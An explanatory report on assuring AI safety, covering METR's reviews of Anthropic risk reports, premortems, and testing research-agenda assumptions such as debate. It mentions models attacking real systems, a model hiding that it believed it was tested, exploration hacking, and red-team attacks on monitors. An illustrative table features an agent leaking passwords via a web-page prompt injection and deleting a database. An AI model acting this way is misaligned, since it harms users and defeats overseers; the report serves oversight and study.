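| Automated research, February report (May 2026) | Extra documents, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up | Could redact or veto |
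| *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models, raw chains of thought and company data | Could redact or withdraw, but not veto |
| Misalignment, August report (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact or veto |
| Automated research, August report (November 2026) | A private version of the report and extensive company data | Could redact, and METR could disclose this |

METR spent about three weeks on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and seven weeks on the February section about automated research. The DeepMind review took three months of part-time work.

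For the Opus 4.6 report, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by asking what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published part of one. Four were labeled "intellectual property", but one of those contained commercially sensitive information instead. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted text, but they know what it looked for.

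By November, METR had much more access but could publish much less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation.

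In its accompanying review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement could matter more to a decision than a complaint about weak reasoning, because a company can tie specific safeguards to a threshold.

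### Who chooses the reviewer?

The DeepMind reviewers chose their own subject and needed only a public document. So did the reviewers of Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic, but points out that only three experts had assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons. In one test, people had two to three hours for a task, while the model had a million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test might understate what the model can do. They couldn't tell whether a larger budget would have changed the score, because they would have needed data from Anthropic.

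METR gets such data by agreement with the company it reviews. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

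METR says that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. It has also published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, including that the evidence in one risk report was inadequate. That is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't resolve the concern about access, because a reviewer that the company can dismiss has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict. METR acknowledged in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls.

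Someone other than management could choose the reviewer. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can appoint members of the company's board, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

### Did any review change a decision?

Several reviews led to changes in documents. Anthropic rewrote parts of its Opus 4.6 report, and had earlier rewritten parts of its 2025 report after METR asked questions about training. METR's two reviews of Opus 4.6 and the review of DeepMind's safety case do not report that any finding delayed a release or restricted a model. These reviews had little chance of doing either, because the models were already in public use when the reviewers finished.

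Some of METR's recommendations would change how Anthropic runs its models, such as expanding monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Even a perfect monitor that read a random 10% of sessions would have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of missing a model that misbehaved in seven sessions. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which METR attacked monitoring systems and each time found new vulnerabilities. A company can fix such vulnerabilities without first settling whether its safety case is sound.

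The clearest change in a risk rating was at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low" in August and attributed the increase to the cybersecurity incidents. In March, METR had questioned the evidence for the "very low" rating but agreed with the rating.

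## Do premortems and assigned critics find real problems?

The models that METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case examined were already in use by the time the reviews were finished. A developer can run a *premortem* before release, in an afternoon and with its own staff. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Experiments show fairly consistently that this makes people less confident in the plan. It is harder to establish whether it helps them find the problems that would actually have made the plan fail, and only some of the studies try.

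### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolite.
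4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until someone has recorded every reason.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Some guides add a sixth step, which is to reread the list every three or four months.

Klein gives two reasons why a premortem should work better than asking what *might* go wrong. People find it easier to explain an event they treat as certain. They can also voice doubts without looking disloyal, because the leader has declared that the project failed and their task is to explain why. In one of Klein's examples, a team was planning to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. Someone who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers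 had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, sets stricter rules for the writing stage. Participants write in silence for up to 20 minutes, because in ordinary brainstorming the loudest people tend to set the direction. The facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. The guide also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. It recommends running the exercise early, since people feel less guilty about criticising a plan that colleagues haven't started to carry out.

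### Where the 30% figure comes from

According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the paper does not support the claim Klein bases on it, that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened.

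Other sources have changed the figure further. EFCOG describes it as an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. A guide from the Alliance for Decision Education gives it as a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which would be worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Extra reasons can still be useful if some of them identify real problems. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons for failure, four of which are real problems. A 30% increase gives it 13. If the extra three are as likely to be real problems as the first ten, the team finds 5.2 real problems on average instead of four. If none of the three is real, the team still finds four and has three more false leads to investigate.

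In a review of ways to reduce bias, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) interpret the 1989 paper more cautiously. They say people explaining an imagined failure tend to think of causes that don't occur to them when they look ahead, and that this should in principle reduce excessive optimism, though it needs more research.

### Lower confidence is not better calibration

In a later test, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them evaluate it under five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

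That recovery should worry anyone who plans to use a premortem on a safety case. A team that lists ten ways its model could cause harm, and then thinks of ten fixes, may feel reassured even though nobody has tested them.

*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a smaller experiment that found the same fall in confidence. In it, 53 students imagined an email from their university's IT department giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students then imagined that the plan had completely failed (the premortem), some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the others, and the effect was large (d = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation). The poster concludes that the premortem led to "better idea generation", but the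 results it reports are ratings of confidence and understanding.

In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem alone or in a group. The poster reports no significant difference in confidence or understanding, and presents this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. But with so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate harm.

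Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a team gives each of its plans a 90% chance of success. A premortem that lowers this estimate to 70% improves the team's calibration if 70% of the plans succeed, but worsens it if 90% do. The student experiments can't show which case applies, because they measured people's confidence in a plan and not whether the plan worked.

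Gandhi's 2021 poster, *Problems with Premortems*, used tasks in which people's own results were at stake. The 2,345 participants in its three studies and pilot predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did a premortem were no more likely than the other groups to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction.

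An AI company's staff could likewise blame an imagined disaster on a brilliant attacker or a reckless competitor when the more likely cause is a filter that nobody tested. A facilitator could counter this by requiring each person to write down at least one cause that the team could have prevented.

### Do premortem teams find more real problems?

In a 2017 field experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six exercises that they had to plan under time pressure. Half used a premortem to evaluate their plans and half used a standard military procedure. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation (sticking to one approach when they should try another), and they took no longer to plan or to finish. The foul counts are more informative than confidence ratings because fouls are actual mistakes. But 52 people make only a modest number of teams, so one strong team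 can change the average a lot.

Two further experiments in the same project compared the premortem with a similar exercise, considering the worst-case scenario. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced, although the kinds differed. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Perhaps assuming that failure is certain helps most when people don't know the plan well, but two experiments that differed in several ways can't establish that.

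Gallop and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment that comes closest to counting real problems. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the real planners had missed. According to Collins, the premortem teams were better at finding those risks. They also listed more risks that a panel of senior academics, judging blind, scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop reports that premortems did better than brainstorming in three of the study's hypothesis tests.

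Because this study used a real case, the teams' answers could be checked against what had happened, which gives it some of the strength of a planted-error experiment. But a single torpedo case has only a few right answers. The team size also implies that there were only between 17 and 25 teams, or about ten using each method.

It's also unclear which part of the premortem helped. In a standard premortem, unlike in brainstorming, people assume that the plan has failed and write alone before anyone speaks. Brainstorming groups produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working separately, so writing alone might account for much of the benefit. An experimenter could test this by adding teams whose members write alone about what might go wrong, without assuming that the plan has failed.

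The largest set of field records comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. EFCOG examined 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and each session took about three hours. Of the 425 risks in projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 from later activity-by-activity reviews of each project.

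The 74% mostly reflects the order of the two methods. The premortem came first, so it was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. The results of the later reviews are more informative, because the risks they added were serious in about the same proportion as those from the premortems. A site that stopped after the premortem would have missed these serious risks. The guide was written by people who use and recommend the method, and it doesn't report which of the 1,232 risks came true. Since the records go back to about 2007, someone at the site could probably work that out.

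Teams may not act on a premortem's warnings, even correct ones. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that each spent a year making a video game. On average, a team came up with 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, for example because it had too many levels, but few teams cut anything back when they revised their plans.

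### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A team can appoint a *devil's advocate*, one person assigned to argue against the plan, instead of asking everyone to imagine failure. In a 1986 experiment, Schweiger and colleagues found that groups that used a devil's advocate or debated two opposing plans made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than groups that simply sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

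Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that assigned dissenters are as useful as sincere ones. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had someone playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters prompted the other members to produce more original ideas, while devil's advocates tended to prompt them to think of further support for what they already believed. One likely explanation is that people don't feel they have to take an objection seriously if they know the speaker was told to make it.

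These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they found real errors, and a sincere dissenter can still be wrong. But the results suggest choosing critics who already doubt the safety case. A company could find them by privately asking staff whether they think the case is sound before it appoints anyone. Anthropic, for instance, could have asked the five employees whose first answers to its Opus 4.6 survey were not reassuring to write the case for those answers.

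A premortem shares some of the devil's advocate's weakness, because everyone knows the failure is imaginary. But it gives people with real doubts an excuse to state them, and the leader doesn't need to know in advance who they are.

### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies use a technique called the *key assumptions check*. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their main conclusion, list the stated and unstated premises behind it, and ask why each one must be true and what could make it false. Its example is the 2002 sniper attacks that killed ten people around Washington. The killers were a black man and a black teenager in a blue car, but it was tempting to assume that the sniper was white, acted alone and drove a white van. The example shows what the technique is for, but whoever wrote it already knew the answer, while an analyst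 in the middle of a case doesn't know which of 20 assumptions to worry about.

Tests of such techniques have been less encouraging than the example. In a small pilot for RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that intelligence reports that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than reports that didn't. Considering more outcomes is little evidence that a report's conclusions are accurate.

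Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) measured the accuracy of 50 intelligence analysts in a test of a related technique, *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which an analyst compares each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. Analysts who had just been trained in the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

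The key assumptions check is a different technique and might do better. The result still matters to an auditor, because the trained analysts were less accurate than the other group, yet only they would have had a completed table to show for their work.

### Can a premortem be both candid and auditable?

In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017), former Pentagon officials Miller and Rosenblum recommend premortems for national security strategy but argue, in effect, that they can't be made auditable. Miller led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and they write that every premortem taught the team and its sponsors something new. But they ran theirs quietly, among people who trusted each other, "and without a written record". They feared that opponents inside the government would tell the secretary of defence that "we found a dozen major problems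 in no more than an hour". They also worried about leaks to the press or Congress, and about participants who might use the exercise to water down the strategy.

An AI company has similar reasons to avoid keeping a record, and could also cite the risk of lawsuits. But without a record, nobody outside the room can confirm that a premortem took place or that anyone learned from it.

Klein's procedure offers a way around this, because everyone writes alone before the discussion starts. The company can keep those first answers, date them, note which version of the safety case people had read, and replace names with codes. An outside evaluator could hold the originals and the key to the codes, so that managers see the reasons but not who gave them. The auditor could then check whether anything in the original answers was missing from the list the team discussed. Some loss of candour is still likely,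 and the company could measure it by asking participants anonymously afterwards whether they had left anything out.

Someone then has to link each reason to an assumption in the safety case, or add the assumption to the register if it's missing, and name an outcome that would show the failure had happened. The three invented entries below concern a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and read web pages for customers.

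| What the participant wrote | Assumption it challenges | Outcome to look for within six months | Response before release | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Participant 4:* "It deleted a customer's live database because it thought it was a test copy." | The agent asks before doing anything it can't undo. | Any permanent deletion without approval | Engineers ran 500 trials with mislabelled databases. The agent deleted six, so they blocked the command. | No deletions |
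| *Participant 7:* "A web page had hidden instructions in it, and the agent sent someone the customer's passwords." | The filter catches instructions hidden in web pages. | Any confirmed leak of this kind | Accepted, because the filter stopped 98% of test attacks. | Happened in month four |
| *Participant 2:* "It asked for permission 200 times a day, so people stopped reading and clicked yes." | Users read a request before they approve it. | Half of all approvals take less than two seconds. | None | Unknown, because nobody recorded approval times |

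The first entry shows why a company shouldn't score a premortem by counting the predictions that came true. Participant 4's prediction would count as wrong because there were no deletions, but the trials had found the fault, and fixing it may have prevented deletions. An entry that led to a change should be scored on whether the team found a real problem when it looked, as it did here.

The second entry is a correct warning that the team dismissed for a bad reason. If the filter stops 98% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An auditor could have pointed this out on the day of the release from the written response alone. The third entry can't be scored because nobody arranged to collect the data, so the company should check before release that it can observe every outcome on the list.

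The failures that nobody predicted are the most informative part of the comparison. Suppose the company has five serious incidents in six months and the premortem had listed two of them. The premortem missed 60%. Unlike the number of correct predictions, this miss rate doesn't penalise the team for preventing a failure it had foreseen. Someone outside the team should decide which entries match which incidents, because an entry as vague as "the agent did something harmful" would match all five. One release will rarely have enough incidents to support a conclusion, so the company would need to combine results from several releases.

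The company could also test whether asking people to imagine that the agent has already failed is worth the effort. At each release, it would randomly assign half the participants to write down why the agent had failed and the other half to write down what might go wrong, with both groups working silently. After a few releases, it could compare how many of the real incidents each half had listed.

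## How can the assumptions of a research agenda be checked?

A research agenda rarely has a set date when its assumptions can be checked, because its claims are about models that don't exist yet and its results can take years. A company, by contrast, can score a premortem six months after a release, because by then it knows which failures happened. The people who wrote the agenda also usually decide what counts as success. If they hoped to understand a model completely but end up with a useful monitoring tool, they can call that progress (it may well be), and nobody has to record that the original expectation was wrong.

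*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research agenda for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches very skilled adults at most non-physical work. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before seeing any, so some of their precautions will turn out to be unnecessary or unworkable. An agenda is therefore partly a bet, and outsiders can judge it only if its assumptions are written down.

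### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues state five assumptions about how AGI will arrive, give evidence for each, and explain how each affects their research. They say what would falsify the first assumption and give most of the conditions that would falsify the last. The falsifying conditions in this table for the other three assumptions are inferences from their text.

| Assumption | What would show it to be false | Position in December 2026 |
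|---|---|---|
| *Current paradigm:* developers will keep improving AI through learning and search, with more computation, more data and better algorithms. | Progress slows to a crawl before models become dangerous, or a different approach takes over. | Holding. Developers still build the leading models this way. |
| *No human ceiling:* AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people. | Performance levels off near the best human level on task after task. | Holding. No such plateau has appeared. |
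| *Uncertain timelines:* powerful AI by 2030 is plausible, and so are later dates. | Evidence that rules out 2030, or that settles the date. | Holding, but little could have falsified it in 20 months. |
| *Acceleration:* AI that does AI research could plausibly set off faster and faster progress. | Automated research brings quickly diminishing returns. | Unresolved. |
| *Approximate continuity:* general abilities won't jump suddenly unless the inputs do. | A large jump across many abilities without a matching rise in computation, data or research effort. | No clear violation, but outsiders can't see the inputs. |

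Shah and colleagues handle the first of their five assumptions best because they also explain what would follow if it were false. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the danger. If a different approach took over, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the plan. Oddly, the agenda's own summary lists only the other four assumptions.

The assumption about acceleration is hard to falsify because it is only a claim that something is plausible. The evidence for it contains a more precise version. Economists estimate a quantity *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of efficiency would also double the research workforce. Each doubling would then come sooner than the last if *r* were above 1,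 and later if *r* were below 1. The best data are from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. An agenda could commit to a measurement of *r* for AI research itself. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which suggests that the question is becoming urgent but doesn't settle the value of *r*.

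DeepMind relies most heavily on the assumption of continuity. This assumption lets the company put off preparing for abilities that aren't yet in sight, and expect to discover its other mistakes by testing each new model. The approach can tolerate jumps in ability that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues searched for tasks on which one step up in scale had taken a model from guessing to over 90% correct, and found only a few. In each of their two examples, the larger model used about ten times as much training computation.

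An outsider would struggle to check this assumption because it concerns how abilities change with inputs, not with time, and companies seldom publish the inputs. Even Shah and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the computation behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The inputs also include research done by AI, so a company could explain almost any sudden jump in abilities by citing a sudden rise in automated research. DeepMind could fix this by giving an outside evaluator a forecast of its next model's scores, based on the planned inputs, before training starts. The evaluator would later publish the error. One study that the agenda cites predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation, which shows how loose "approximate" currently is.

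The agenda also relies on assumptions outside the list. Its plan to prevent misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in large models from a few central developers. If someone could assemble the same abilities from parts that are easy to copy, restricting access to one part wouldn't help. Shah and colleagues also set aside the risk that a model's goals will drift as it learns during use, because models were much worse than people at learning new skills that way. They recommend monitoring that ability and mention ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI in December 2024, four months before DeepMind published the agenda. Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals drift, but the agenda gives no score at which DeepMind would reconsider the risk, so nobody can tell whether o3's result should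 have led it to do so.

### Working backwards from a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) found the assumptions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* by imagining the safety case that a developer would one day want to present and asking what evidence each claim in it would need.

The sketch concerns *debate*, a training method in which two copies of a model argue about an answer, a human judge (or a model imitating one) picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, so that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In the sketch, a developer has trained an AI research agent this way. It works in an offline datacentre, which the developer resets after each task. The safety case makes four main claims:

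1. Training has taught the model to debate well.
2. A model that debates well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. It will remain about as accurate in use, because training continues.
4. In this setting, a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues split each claim into smaller ones until they reached boxes for evidence, two of which they left blank. One needs evidence that the main threat to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues admit that their view of this threat is "mostly a hunch". The other blank box needs evidence that small changes in the judges' probabilities won't change the final answer. Several of the filled boxes describe evidence that nobody has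 yet, including a guarantee that the model isn't exploration hacking.

These gaps became a list of research problems, and the sketch formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. A reader can trace each project back to the claim that depends on it and see what would fail without it. For example, if nobody finds a way to rule out exploration hacking, the first claim fails, and so does the overall argument, even if the other three claims hold.

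The sketch also shows where an agenda needs numbers. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, and five bad ones are enough to sabotage a research paper. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%. If each has a 0.5% chance, it is about 56%. So "mostly honest" isn't precise enough to support the fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues also warn that copies of a model might coordinate, in which case the bad actions would not be independent.

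*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised AI safety researchers for writing safety cases that justify a finished model. This sketch largely avoids that problem because it came before the techniques it describes and its central evidence is theory about training. Buhl and colleagues also say openly that they don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind yet. In the experiments they cite, debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the benefit hasn't carried over to settings where debaters have little or no such advantage. The sketch doesn't give a date or a result that would lead AISI to give up on debate, so readers can't tell when its writers' optimism about several gaps in the argument would no longer be justified.

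### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete explanation of how a neural network produces its behaviour, by breaking the network into parts people can understand. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had spent the past year moving towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

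The team appears to have revised its expectation that full understanding of models would come soon enough to be the main way interpretability contributes to safety. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on these translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

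Lindsey's other reasons are two problems that Anthropic needs to address. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may catch less. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models attacked real computer systems. These would be good reasons to change course even if the older research had been going well. The update is therefore evidence that full understanding won't come in time to help with these problems, but only weak evidence that it can't be achieved.

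Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that interpretability research was on the right track and might succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. He also set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. The goal has a date, but it doesn't list the problems or define "reliably", so two people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it.

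The team's publications were a better guide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described the translation method in May. Anthropic had already used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year before Anthropic's, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 1 December 2025). By the summer of 2026, a careful reader could have guessed where Anthropic was heading. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any result that would have counted against the older goal, so the reader couldn't have said that the goal had been missed.

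Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion about the same goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the goal is still viable, citing progress in finding simpler explanations that match what networks do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata suggests as a working hypothesis that networks are far easier to read than the field had believed. Almost none of the last layer's neurons in an early image model made sense to researchers, but 99–100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the design. If Cammarata is right about large language models too, Anthropic changed course just as the old goal was becoming easier. Researchers had not agreed on a test that could settle the disagreement.

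Anthropic has made a more checkable research commitment elsewhere. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 to build an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" and named the report it would use to judge the result. It declared success on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological filters that ran from April to September.

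This goal has a date, a comparison and a stated level of confidence. But Anthropic judged its own work, and its criterion, whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic also ran the bounties it had to beat, so a poorly advertised bounty would have made the goal easier to meet. An outside judge could have removed most of these doubts.

### How other sciences commit researchers in advance

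For decades, some researchers in psychology and medicine have chosen their hypotheses after seeing the data. The simplest remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers file a dated plan in a public registry before they collect data.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of heart-disease treatments funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Other things also changed over those decades, such as the standard of ordinary care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

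Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. Claesen and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that only two followed their plans exactly. Nine departed from theirs without disclosing any of the changes.

In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers have results, and promises to publish whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

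The format was not assigned at random. Researchers may choose it when they expect a negative result or want to repeat a doubtful study, and 41 of the 71 were replications. But the share was still only 50% among the 30 original studies.

Self-selection also can't easily explain the 96%. A study with 80% *power* has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% would have found support. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to be almost always right and to run much larger studies than usual. More likely, negative results went unpublished or researchers adjusted their analyses. But the comparison can't show how much of the 52-point gap the format would remove if everyone had to use it.

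Opponents tend to reject each other's tests. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they agree on an experiment beforehand, and each side writes down what it expects. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness did this in a study published in 2025, and researchers committed to neither theory tested 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but readers could see which predictions had failed.

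In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement about AI risk for two months. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Discussion barely narrowed the gap, partly because they disagreed mostly about events far in the future. A research agenda therefore needs predictions that can be checked within a year or two.

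All three tools were designed mainly for single studies. A team could preregister every experiment in its agenda and report them all honestly without ever asking whether the combined results justify continuing. The team also needs to register the decision about whether to continue.

### Applying assurance methods to a book

Some arguments about future AI are not tied to any experiment. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reported an attempt by Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues to analyse one such argument with safety-case methods. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would wipe out humanity. The RobotCorp example came from the same 12-week project.

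The team split the book's main claim into four parts, all of which have to be true:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. The resulting system's goals would not include human survival.
3. It would overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final and would come without a usable warning.

The book also calls for an international treaty. The team pointed out that this needs two more claims, which the book argues far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. A reader who gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the main claim 41% (0.8⁴). If the reader gives the two treaty claims 80% on the same terms, the chance that all six are true is 26%. The lower figure wouldn't refute the case for a treaty, because a government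 could reasonably act on a much smaller chance of extinction, but separating the claims helps the reader see which ones to argue about.

One premise is that AI becomes more capable with more computation and data. The team judged that this has held well enough so far but may not hold all the way to superintelligence. The premise is close to DeepMind's first assumption, so the same evidence would support or weaken both. Another premise, that a misaligned AI would hide its goals until it was sure of winning, is harder to test because good behaviour before then fits the book's argument and the opposite view equally well.

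The trial couldn't establish whether the book is right. The team gave examples of evidence for the argument without weighing them, and suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious objections. It ran out of time to write the statement in which a decision-maker explains how well they understand the case. For RobotCorp, it devised tests of that understanding, but nobody took them. The team considered the method useful, but Bloomfield had developed it, and no second group read the same book without it. In an adversarial collaboration, Yudkowsky or Soares would at least have approved the four claims first.

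### Turning an assumption into a test

Exploration hacking is the gap in the debate agenda that most needs a test. The commitment below is invented, and neither AISI nor Apollo Research has agreed to it.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Researchers can tell when a model has avoided a strategy that training would have rewarded. |
| Prediction, registered 1 January 2027 | By 31 December 2027, AISI's method will identify at least 16 of 20 models that do this, and wrongly flag at most 3 of 20 that don't. |
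| Test | Outside researchers train 40 debating models and secretly teach half of them to hold back winning arguments. A sceptic of debate helps to design the training. AISI can examine all 40 but doesn't know which are which. |
| Judge | Apollo Research approves the design beforehand, keeps the key, declares any contracts with AISI and publishes the score whatever it is. |
| Stopping condition | If the method finds 12 to 15 with at most 3 false alarms, AISI gets one retry with 40 new models by 30 June 2028. After any other failure, it stops using debate as the main support for an alignment safety case and moves the researchers to other work. |

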